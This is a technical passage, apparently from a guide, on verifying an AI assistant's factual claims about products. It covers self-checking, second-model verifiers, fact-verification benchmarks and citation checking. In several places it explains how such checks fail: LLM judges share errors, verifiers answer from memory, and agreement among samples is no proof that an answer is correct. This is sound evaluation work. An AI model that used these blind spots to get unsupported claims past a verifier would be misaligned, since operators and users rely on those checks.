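| Separate verification, added to the evidence list (Scales and colleagues) | F1 on list questions | 81 | 83 |
| Smaller model answers again (Hsu and colleagues) | Share of listed answers that are correct | 19.2 | 26.7 |
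| Smaller model answers again (Hsu and colleagues) | Share of expected short answers found, ambiguous questions | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Smaller model answers again (Hsu and colleagues) | Share of expected claims covered, "how" and "why" questions | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Candidates compared in a search agent (Li and colleagues) | Exactly correct answers, average of four test sets | 30.1 | 34.7 |

Most of these gains have more than one cause. CaLM reads additional documents in each round, and STEC runs several searches per question, so both would probably have improved somewhat without a verifier. The cleanest comparison comes from Scales and colleagues, whose separate verification step raised the score by two points on a test of 100 questions, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model also reasoned in ordinary prose before filling in the form, adding verification lowered the score from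 76 to 74.

A builder should start by having the drafting model write out its evidence, which takes little extra compute and accounts for most of the improvement in that study. A second pass by the same model adds little accuracy. The models in these tests are old (Scales and colleagues used Gemini 1.5), and a stronger model may gain even less from a second pass.

STEC also has to choose one of the candidates, even if all of them are bad. A filter needs a "none of these" option, because it can't rely on the agent to decline when it lacks evidence. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) tested 25 models on 200 questions that required following a trail through Wikipedia, and found that they almost never declined to answer when they lacked the evidence. The paper's search workflow, EvidenceLoop, gives every retrieved passage an identifier and stores the full text next to the agent's summaries. This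 design is worth copying because a verifier that sees only the agent's summary of a review can't catch a mistake in the summary.

### Checking without any outside text

Some methods have the model check its own answer without consulting the passage. This takes little compute and works even when the model answered from memory.

In **chain-of-verification**, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its individual statements, answers them and revises the draft. Scales and colleagues report that this raised the share of correct items in one model's lists from 12% to 22%, so almost four in five items were still wrong. They also cite earlier findings that self-correction largely fails on reasoning problems and helps mainly when an answer divides naturally into parts, as a list does.

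Checking for **agreement among repeated samples** can expose a guess because language models choose their words partly at random. A model guessing the weight of a tent may give 1.4 kg once and 2.1 kg the next time. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $p$, the chance that all of $k$ independent samples repeat it is $p^k$. With 15 samples and $p = 0.5$, that is about 1 in 33,000. With $p = 0.99$, it is 86%, so the check usually misses the error.

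*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated the wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples from those that varied. It scored detection methods by how often they rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. A method based on how much the samples differ in meaning scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones.

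Larger models in the same family made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated. These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, well behind today's best. If the pattern has continued, resampling can't detect a growing share of the remaining errors. A filter can flag answers when samples disagree, but it should never count agreement as evidence that an answer is correct.

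A second model can cross-examine the first, again with no text to consult. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a method in which a "prover" defends its answer with three to five smaller claims and a "verifier" attacks the weakest of them. The system trusts an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it under questioning. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system trusted 77% of the answers to a set of graduate-level science questions. Of those, 84.2% were correct, about 30 percentage points higher than for the remaining answers.

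The same approach failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. With weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were no more accurate than rejected ones, and sometimes less accurate. A verifier that doesn't know the subject and has no passage to check against can judge only whether the argument sounds coherent, and the argument for a wrong answer can be very coherent.

### Errors that both models share

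An objection to this approach is that one language model shouldn't judge another, because both learned from much the same text and will make the same mistakes. The evidence for shared mistakes is strong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader marked any mistake the two models shared as correct.

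Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges each err on 8% of cases, both will be wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is wrong too about six times in ten.

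Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

With $n = 3$ and $\bar\rho = 0.56$, the three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A filter that requires three leading models to agree therefore gets less than half the information that three independent judges would provide.

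A result from Tan and colleagues is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, although it seems to point the other way. On questions where one model kept repeating a wrong answer, Tan and colleagues found that a second model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That percentage is out of all such questions, including those the second model got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only cases where both models were wrong. The models in Tan and colleagues' study could also write any answer, rather than choose among three wrong ones. Together, the results suggest that a second model catches many of the first one's errors but often makes the same error when it is wrong.

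The standard reply to the objection is that checking an answer against a text is easier than recalling a fact. Kim and colleagues' models had to answer from memory. A verifier given the specification sheet can read the Tarn 2's weight there, so what it learned in training matters much less.

CaLM gives this reply some support. A 13-billion-parameter verifier improved the answers of much stronger models and did better than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The verifier also scored higher when given only the cited documents than when given everything the large model had read (27.5 versus 25.6 on an average of answer and citation scores).

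Hsu and colleagues also had the large model verify its own answers, the setup in which shared errors should matter most. With GPT-3.5, the average score was 19.8 with no verification, 22.0 with self-verification and 23.7 with the small verifier. With Google's text-unicorn, the scores were 24.6, 27.2 and 27.5. The separate verifier did better in both cases, but self-verification was still useful when the model had a text to check its answer against.

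The reply doesn't cover models that misread a text in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge at grading work against written criteria, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. One possible cause was that the judges read everything too literally, but the data couldn't confirm or rule this out. Operators most need to know how often an assistant and its verifier misread a passage in the same way, which neither Kim and colleagues' test nor the three-judge comparison measures.

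Choosing a very different verifier may help. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 judges was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the three best alone (93.3%). A verifier's independence helps little if the verifier is often wrong. A small model is a better choice for checking passages, where CaLM's results suggest that it loses less accuracy.

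The reply also fails if the verifier doesn't use the text. Hsu and colleagues warn that large models can rely too heavily on memory even when they have documents to read. If the assistant and the verifier have both memorized that the Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg, the verifier may approve the claim even when the page it is checking never mentions weight. An operator can test for this by changing 1.4 kg to 1.9 kg on a copy of the specification sheet and running the check again. If the verifier still accepts 1.4 kg, it is answering from memory.

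## Finding evidence for a claim and judging it

If the assistant wrote "The Quillfell Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg" from memory, the filter has no passage to check it against and has to find one. A fact verification system does this in four steps:

1. It turns the claim into search queries, such as "Quillfell Tarn 2 specifications".
2. It retrieves documents that match the queries, from the web or a fixed collection.
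3. It selects the few passages that bear most closely on the claim.
4. A verifier reads the claim and those passages, then labels the claim supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

A mistake at any step can end in the same wrong label, so the label alone doesn't tell an engineer what to fix.

### FEVER's evidence rule

FEVER, the benchmark that made the three labels standard, deals with this by grading the evidence too. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning by adding a negation or swapping a name. Annotators who hadn't seen the original sentence then labeled each claim and marked the sentences that justified the label.

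A system gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns a complete set of evidence sentences. For example, the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" requires two sentences, one from a Wikipedia page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one from a page that gives the county's population rank. A system that returns only one of them gets no credit, even if its label is correct.

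Thorne and colleagues' own system labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right. More than a third of its correct labels therefore lacked the right evidence. A filter should count those labels as failures, as TREC's strict evaluation did.

### Real claims and the open web

FEVER's claims came from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia usually had a page about them. AVeriTeC, a dataset from 2023, uses claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, with evidence from the open web. Annotators record the evidence as questions and answers, and the evidence must predate the claim. AVeriTeC also adds a fourth label, for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

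The AVeriTeC organizers run contests in which a verdict counts only if the system's evidence covers enough of the annotators' evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first contest, and *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports the second. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, which used claims that combine text with images.

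| Contest | Test claims | Best score | Test of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,215 | 63% | Words shared with the annotators' evidence |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 33% | More than half of the annotators' facts covered |
| 2026, with images | 352 | 55% | Evidence score above 0.3 |

The drop from 63% to 33% doesn't mean that the systems got worse, because the 2025 contest limited entrants to open models on one graphics card and an average of a minute per claim, and replaced the evidence test. Akhtar and colleagues found that the old test had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence. The new test, in which a language model compares the facts, had a correlation of about 0.4 with ratings of coverage.

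*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's account, lists the top five 2025 systems' scores on both tests. The winning system scored 41% on the old test and 33% on the new one. Another system scored highest on the old test, at 49%, but only 20% on the new one. A fact-checking system's published accuracy therefore means little unless readers know how the test counted evidence.

### Writing the query and choosing the passages

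Searching for the claim alone often misses the evidence. On a sample of 20 AVeriTeC claims, Akhtar and colleagues found complete evidence for only 6 this way. Searches using questions written by a model found it for 9, and searches using questions written by annotators found it for 16. The organizers' full list of queries found it for 19, but they had based some queries on the correct answers, which a filter doesn't have.

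To check a claim that the Quillfell Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg, a filter should search with questions, such as "How much does the Quillfell Tarn 2 weigh?" At least one query should leave out the claimed figure, because searching for "Tarn 2 1.4 kg" favors pages that repeat the number over pages that correct it.

The search engine can match words or meanings. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 128 claims with known evidence among 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. Keyword search gave the verifier complete evidence for 86 claims, search by meaning for 111, and a combination for 109. Results may differ for claims about products. Names such as "Tarn 1" and "Tarn 2" are close in meaning and only an exact match reliably separates them, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

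### SAFE's search-and-rate loop

Google DeepMind's SAFE searches the web for each claim separately. A language model writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another query. After five searches by default, it decides whether the collected results support the claim. *HalluLens* (2025) lists the model as GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined a sample of 100 disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. On that basis, they described its performance as superhuman.

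If the sample is representative and one side was right in each dispute, the raters were wrong on about 21% of all facts ($0.28 \times 0.76$) and SAFE on about 7%. Both figures leave out errors that SAFE and the raters shared, since nobody rechecked the facts they agreed on. The figures also depend on the researchers' recheck being right.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, objected that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. The objection is fair, because if the raters were wrong on a fifth of the facts, beating them doesn't show that SAFE matches a professional fact-checker.

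A later test used a better answer key. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 facts from biographies, and took the majority verdict on each. SAFE agreed with that verdict 84.5% of the time, and the paper's own method, BAFE, agreed 89.3%. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact.

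So one search did better than five. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates in SAFE's results, along with snippets that could mislead the model because they had too little context. But biographies are an easy case for a method that starts with Wikipedia, which is unlikely to have a page on something like a new tent.

The extra searches are also slow and expensive. Without parallel processing, SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, while BAFE took 7 minutes and cost $0.07. With either method, a filter that holds back an answer until the checks finish would have to run them in parallel.

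### Small dedicated verifiers

The final judgment may not need a large model. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024, is a small model trained only to decide whether a passage supports a claim. GPT-4 wrote documents for its training in which two sentences together support a fact but neither is enough alone. Deleting one of them produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim.

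A document might support the claim "The Tarn 2 is lighter than the Tarn 1" by giving the Tarn 2's weight in one sentence and the Tarn 1's in another. Without the Tarn 1's weight, the document still mentions both tents and contains most of the claim's words, but it no longer supports the claim. Training on such pairs teaches the model that shared words aren't enough to show support. Tang and colleagues also made examples starting from real documents, by having GPT-4 summarize them and then removing sentences from the documents.

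LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark used to test MiniCheck, combines existing collections of passages and mostly AI-written claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. A 770-million-parameter MiniCheck roughly matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost. The benchmark supplies every passage, so it doesn't test search. It also has only two labels, so it doesn't distinguish claims that the passage contradicts from claims that it never mentions.

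A newer comparison, *Stop or Clarify* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2027), shows that limit. It adapted MiniCheck to three labels and let it search for passages. MiniCheck got 36.3% of scientific claims right, while always answering "supported" would have scored 41.3%. On FEVER it got 55.3%, about the same as a general 7-billion-parameter model with no evidence (55.6%). These scores mainly show that a checker trained on two labels is a poor fit for three, but a filter that withholds every unsupported claim needs only two.

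Larger general models don't have a clear advantage once the evidence has been found. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters the same passages for 215 claims with a definite answer. The smallest model wrongly answered "not enough evidence" on 17 of them, the largest on 28 and the worst on 82. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini came within two points of OpenAI's o1-preview at 1/766 of the model cost. Neither test included a dedicated checker or one of today's leading models, so an operator choosing between the two kinds should test both on claims the filter actually receives.

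### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Small differences between verifiers may come from errors in the answer key. Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 FEVER examples and found 91.2% fully correct. Four had the wrong label, and most of the other faulty examples had the right label but insufficient evidence, so a perfect system could still lose points under the evidence rule.

The list of acceptable evidence was also incomplete. The ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the evidence that expert annotators found when they searched Wikipedia without a time limit. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the organizers reviewed new evidence from entrants' systems and used it to extend the test set.

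Some labels depend on how much a reader may infer. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" doesn't refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two citizenships. But Pavlíček and colleagues found that the answer key counts the claim that a *Planet of the Apes* film is a horror film as refuted because Wikipedia calls it science fiction, even though a film can be both. Their verifier followed the same reasoning as in the Shakira example, so its answer was marked wrong.

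To guard against such errors, AVeriTeC has a second annotator choose a label from the evidence alone. If the two annotators disagree, another pair repeats the work, and the organizers discard the claim if that pair also disagrees. LLM-AggreFact reuses labels from older datasets, including any mistakes in them. Xie and colleagues also found that some claims in the datasets they used lacked adequate grounding. A lead of one or two points on any of these benchmarks is weak evidence that one verifier is better than another.

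### What "not enough evidence" means

The label has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In FEVER, it means that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, while in Dong and colleagues' system it means that the available evidence can't. A filter can detect only the second case, because it can't check the whole web.

A search can come up short even when good evidence exists, and the contests show several ways this happens.

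- **The page doesn't load properly.** The 2025 AVeriTeC collection has about 1,019 web addresses per claim, but only 593 yielded usable text. In 2026, Cao and colleagues report, one team found that login walls had left many entries empty, while others held only menus and cookie notices. By fetching the pages again with an automated browser, the team increased the text about the written claims by 24.4%.
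- **The right page gets lost among the others.** Pavlíček and colleagues had 39 AVeriTeC claims for which the collection contained every page that the annotators cited. All the cited pages reached the verifier for only 6 of them.
- **The verifier doesn't use the evidence.** In a separate test with very small collections, 34 claims that were clearly true or false ended as "not enough evidence". For 33 of the 34, the verifier had the complete evidence in front of it.

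In 18 of those 33 cases, a fixed rule overturned the verifier's verdict. One rule required an extra check of who said what whenever a claim contained a reporting verb. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the rule misclassified "states" as a verb. Engineers should log the verdict before and after such rules, since otherwise the rules' mistakes look like caution in the verifier.

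But not all of these errors matter to a filter. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The verifier's reasoning correctly identified the claim as false, but its verdict field read "supported". Because no passage backed this verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough evidence". The benchmark counts this as an error, but the rule prevented a false acceptance. Of the 23 AVeriTeC claims wrongly labeled "not enough evidence", 19 were false, and a filter that withholds every unsupported claim would have correctly withheld them.

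### Definite verdicts without good evidence

The opposite error, giving a definite verdict without enough evidence, is more dangerous. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a system on 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence". It got 49 right when searching small collections, most of which had no passage on the claim's subject, but only 14 when searching all of Wikipedia. Nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

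The verifier seems to give a verdict when it finds pages on the right subject, even if they don't settle the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the passages backed the verdicts, so some may have been justified. But the AVeriTeC results suggest the same problem. When human evaluators judged the systems' submitted evidence insufficient, the systems had answered "supported" 30% of the time and "refuted" 41%. No 2025 entrant scored above 0.1 (out of 1) on claims labeled as having insufficient evidence.

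Training may be part of the cause. FEVER's "not enough evidence" claims come with no passages, so Thorne and colleagues had to create training examples by pairing each claim with either a sentence from a related page or a random sentence. Random sentences teach a model to recognize irrelevant text. It is harder to recognize that relevant text lacks the needed evidence, as when a detailed review of the Tarn 2 never mentions its weight. A filter's test set should include many examples like that.

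### New and obscure products

How much an empty search says about a claim depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and $r$ the probability that the search finds support for a true claim. If the search never finds support for a false one, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no support found}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

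Suppose that 90% of the assistant's claims about tent weights are true. For a famous tent, the search might find the weight 95% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the probability that the claim is true from 90% to 31%. For a tent that a small workshop launched last week, the search might succeed only 30% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the probability only to 86%.

A filter that treats both results the same will either pass invented details about famous products or reject honest claims about new ones. Rejecting those claims would also favor large brands, because they have the most reviews and pages.

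The filter can estimate $r$ by running a comparable search whose answer it already knows. If it easily finds weights for the Tarn 1 and Tarn 3 but none for the Tarn 2, the gap is suspicious. If it can't find the weight of any Quillfell tent, the search is more likely to be the problem. The filter should then record what happened instead of storing a single "not enough evidence" label.

| Result of the search | Likely explanation | Next step |
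|---|---|---|
| The maker's page doesn't load | Failed search | Fetch it again with a full browser |
| Pages describe the tent but not its weight | The wrong pages for this claim | Search for the missing detail |
| Nothing about the maker or its tents | New, obscure or invented | Look up the maker and the product name |
| Weights for the maker's other tents only | Invented, dropped or very new model | Check the maker's current catalog |
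| A passage gives the weight, but the verifier abstains | Judging error | Match the figure with a fixed rule |

If the problem remains, the filter can tell the user that it couldn't confirm the weight, but not that the tent doesn't exist.

### When to stop searching

SAFE runs the same number of searches for every claim, whether its subject is famous or obscure. In FIRE, a system by Xie and colleagues, the model either gives a verdict or searches again after each step, depending on its confidence. Compared with earlier systems, FIRE reduced model costs by an average factor of 7.6 and search costs by 16.5, with slightly better accuracy.

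FIRE's rule isn't safe for a filter as it stands, because a confident model can approve a claim without searching, even when it makes the same error as the assistant. Xie and colleagues also tried requiring at least one search, which is better for a filter. Their tests don't show how FIRE handles missing evidence, because FIRE can answer only "true" or "false" and they removed the "not supported" claims from two of their four datasets.

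Models often repeat nearly the same query, even when told to look for something new. In tests, stopping after two very similar queries or results cut search costs by about a third, with no loss of accuracy.

More elaborate searching has brought little benefit so far. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with a method that let the model ask for a missing fact and search again. In their most controlled run, the extra searches raised the score by one to four points but required more than twice as many model calls. They also tested an agent that planned its own searches. On 714 new claims, it made almost nine model calls per claim and scored 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search.

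The agent also delivered complete evidence to the verifier less often, for 233 of 488 claims compared with 309 for the single search. In an earlier run, the agent found some evidence but left it out of its final selection. A stronger model than the 9-billion-parameter one tested might search better, but an operator should measure that before paying for it.

The newest methods try to predict whether another search will help. *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) searches again only if it estimates at least a 10% chance that the new results will make the question answerable. It rewords the query if the last search added little, and it can abstain. On question-answering tests, it had an F1 score of 0.572, compared with 0.555 for a fixed series of searches, and used 39% fewer tokens. But its estimate of whether a question is answerable can reflect what the model learned in training, so a filter would still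 need a separate check that the retrieved passages support the claim.

Dong and colleagues predict the value of a search from how much similar searches helped before. On their scientific claims, accuracy rose from 36.3% with no extra search to 71.3% with one, and allowing more brought no further gain. This is limited evidence that the system can tell when to stop, because it made exactly one extra search for each of these claims and a general language model also helped settle the labels.

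A reasonable default is to run one good search, follow up with one more for a specific missing fact, and then stop. Claims that could cost the user money or cause injury may justify more searches, especially if the first search found a relevant page that wouldn't load.

### Old facts, arithmetic and combined sources

**Claims that go out of date.** The benchmarks are a poor test of whether a system detects outdated evidence. FEVER uses a copy of Wikipedia from June 2017, and AVeriTeC excludes evidence published after the claim, but a shopping filter needs the newest page available. The filter should store the date of each page and set a maximum age for each kind of fact. A price may be outdated after a day, while a product's listed weight can be used until the maker changes the model.

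**Arithmetic.** The 2025 AVeriTeC systems averaged 0.16 on numerical claims, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 on other types. Pavlíček and colleagues saw their verifier abstain even when it only had to divide one stated count by another to check a percentage. A program can do that division once the verifier has extracted the figures.

The figures must also measure the same thing. One claim in AVeriTeC is that the United States has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions. In the evidence, emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose about 3.4% in 2018, but the 2018 figure covers only carbon dioxide. A program that added 3.4% to the 2017 total would get a meaningless number, even with correct arithmetic. The annotators labeled the claim as conflicting or cherry-picked because whether emissions fell depends on the years chosen.

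Checking some claims requires linking facts from several sources. Pavlíček and colleagues use the example "The founder of Acme was born in France." One passage names the founder as Mira, another says that Mira was born in Alder, and a third says that Alder is a city in France. A search for the original claim can easily miss the third passage, because that passage mentions neither Acme nor its founder.

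One solution is to find the founder first and put the name into the next query. Pavlíček and colleagues built a system that did this and checked each intermediate answer against a quotation. It scored 14 to 23 points lower than a single search, partly because one badly formatted reply anywhere in the chain made the whole task fail. A filter could reserve this method for claims that need it and fall back on the single search if a step fails.

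The verifier also has to judge the passages together. One of Pavlíček and colleagues' rules required at least one passage to support the claim by itself, and it overturned correct verdicts that relied on two passages combined. FEVER's rule is better because it accepts a set of sentences that together provide enough evidence, but the filter still has to confirm that the sentences all describe the same thing.

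## Requiring citations and checking them

Searching for evidence is slow and often fails. An operator can avoid much of that search by requiring the assistant to cite a source for each claim. The filter then only has to check whether the citation is genuine and whether the cited passage supports the claim.

### Training a model to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained to back each answer with a quotation from a web page. The system sends the question to Google Search, and the model reads the results, then writes the answer, the page's title and the quotation in a fixed format. While the model writes the quotation, the program blocks any continuation that doesn't match the page, so the quotation has to be verbatim. Without this constraint, about 75%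 of the quotations were exact.

An exact quotation can still be irrelevant, so the training also used human ratings. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation alone would convince a reader that the whole answer is true). They also chose the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learned from 33,242 such comparisons to predict the raters' choices. GopherCite drafts many answers to each question and shows the one that the reward model scores highest.

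Raters judged the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. Picking the best of 64 drafts made a large difference, since the first draft alone passed on only 50% of the factual questions. The test sets had 115 and 121 questions, so the 80% and 67% figures could each be off by six or seven points.

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score is below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. For every 100 factual questions, it then gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 when it answers everything, so the threshold removes 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. It does better on explanations, removing 19 bad answers and 11 good ones.

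### Asking for citations, or adding them later

Most operators can't retrain a model, but they can ask for citations in the prompt. OpenAI's guide to citation formatting recommends labeling each piece of source material with a stable identifier, such as "block1", which the model repeats after the text that the piece supports. A piece can be a document, a block of text or a range of lines. OpenAI suggests blocks for most systems, because a whole document is too imprecise and line ranges are harder for models to cite. The sample prompt forbids inventing an identifier, but the model may invent one anyway, so the developer's program still has to extract and validate the citations.

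Asking a model for citations works badly when it has no sources to draw on. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) lists studies in which models invented between 18% and 95% of their references, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) included a control condition without a request for references, and it attributes the invented references entirely to the prompt. A filter that requires citations from a model without search would therefore cause some of the errors it has to catch.

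Another option is to let the assistant write first and have a program attach sources afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compared the two approaches on ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations. ChatGPT scored 73.6 for citation recall and 72.5 for citation precision (both defined below) when it received five passages and instructions to cite them. When it answered from memory and a program then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence, both scores fell to 26.7. The answers from memory were almost as accurate, containing 38.3% of the expected facts compared with 40.4% for those written with the passages. The model often answered correctly, but the program couldn't find a passage that supported the answer as written.

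Adding citations after an answer is written works much better if the model that wrote it had the source passages at the time. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed the citations from answers by Llama 3.1 70B and used an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task to add new ones. Recall fell from 61.4 to 54.8, but precision rose from 58.1 to 65.9. A filter could use such a model to find the likely passage for each uncited claim, then check the claim against that passage as usual.

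### Interfaces that return pointers

Some providers build citation into their APIs. The developer supplies documents, and the API returns an answer with pointers to passages in them. Anthropic's *Citations* explains how this works for Claude models. The API splits each document into sentences, and the model writes its citations in a compact standard format. A program then converts the citations into locations and copies out the cited text, so the model can't misquote it.

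Developers had already built this themselves. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, credits Matt Yeung with describing the pattern as "Deterministic Quoting", and notes that developers using Anthropic's interface still have to find the relevant documents.

Anthropic guarantees that the citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, but not that the cited sentence supports the claim. The interface also doesn't ensure that every claim gets a citation, so Anthropic advises developers who extract particular values from a document to check that each value has at least one. If a prompt is only for structured data, the response may contain few citations or none.

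Pointers also can't cover everything the model reads. The model can't cite scanned pages without extractable text, or the title and background notes that a developer attaches to a document. Suppose "Quillfell Tarn 2" appears only in the title of the specification sheet. The interface can return the sentence "Weight: 1.4 kg", but a verifier that sees only this sentence can't tell which tent it describes, so the filter should send the title too.

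Interfaces that search the web may cite a page without identifying the relevant passage. In an example from Firebase (2025), Google's platform for app developers, the first 85 characters of an answer about a football final are linked only to a page on aljazeera.com. OpenAI's web search returns the address, title and location of each cited source, and its terms require apps to make the citations visible and clickable. To check whether a cited page supports a claim, a filter would have to open the page and find the relevant passage itself. MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* describes SymGen, a research system that can cite a single cell in a database, which would suit data such as a table of tent weights.

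Having a program manage the references prevents most invented ones but has little effect on whether the references support the claims. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe CiteVerify, which their company, FirstPrinciples, built to check its AI-written physics reports. When a model wrote the reference lists, CiteVerify found faults in 12 of 725 citations, including two invented references. After a program began managing the lists, it found faults in 2 of 907 citations and no invented references. But CiteVerify flagged the source as contradicting the claim in about 2% of cases both before and after the change.

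### Scoring the citations

The usual standard for judging a citation is **attribution to identified sources**, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement meets it if a reader of the named source would agree that "according to this source, the statement is true". A verifier tests the same relation when it checks for support, but this standard also requires the system to name the source, so a true statement with no source fails. In the paper, human annotators applied the standard to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

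ALCE automates this judgment. It treats each sentence as a statement $s_i$ with a set of cited passages $C_i$. An entailment model $\phi$ returns 1 if the passages it receives, taken together, support the sentence, and 0 otherwise. **Citation recall** is the share of the $n$ sentences that have at least one citation and full support:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1]$$

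**Citation precision** is the share of citations that count as useful. A citation $c$ counts if its sentence has full support and $c$ is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

Take a three-sentence answer about the tent with four citations.

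| Sentence | Cited page | Supports it alone? | Sentence counts for recall | Citation counts for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg. | Tarn 2 specification sheet | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| | Quillfell's home page, which gives no weights | No | | 0 |
| It is 300 g lighter than the Tarn 1. | Tarn 2 specification sheet | No | 1 | 1 |
| | Tarn 1 specification sheet | No | | 1 |
| It costs $289. | None | | 0 | |

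Recall is 2/3, or 67%, because the price has no citation. Precision is 3/4, or 75%, because the home page is irrelevant. The specification sheet supports the first sentence without it. Both specification sheets cited in the second sentence count, because removing either would leave the comparison unsupported. If the assistant had also cited the home page for the price, recall would have stayed at 67% and precision would have fallen to 3/5, or 60%.

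Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's automatic judgments matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. They acknowledge that precision gives no credit for partial support, which is a weakness. For example, the sentence "It weighs 1.4 kg and costs $289" scores zero on both measures if it cites only a specification sheet that gives the weight but not the price. A filter avoids this by splitting the sentence into separate claims first. Published scores also depend on the exact definition of precision. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers at 40% precision under ALCE's definition and 72% under its own.

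An answer can have high citation scores without being good. An assistant could get nearly perfect scores by pasting in the top search result and citing it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised average recall from 73.6 to 84.8, but the answers still contained about 40% of the expected facts.

### Four checks, from cheapest to hardest

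A filter has to evaluate each citation separately. It should start with the checks that need no language model, because any later judgment about a quotation is worthless if the quotation is made up.

| Check | Method | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
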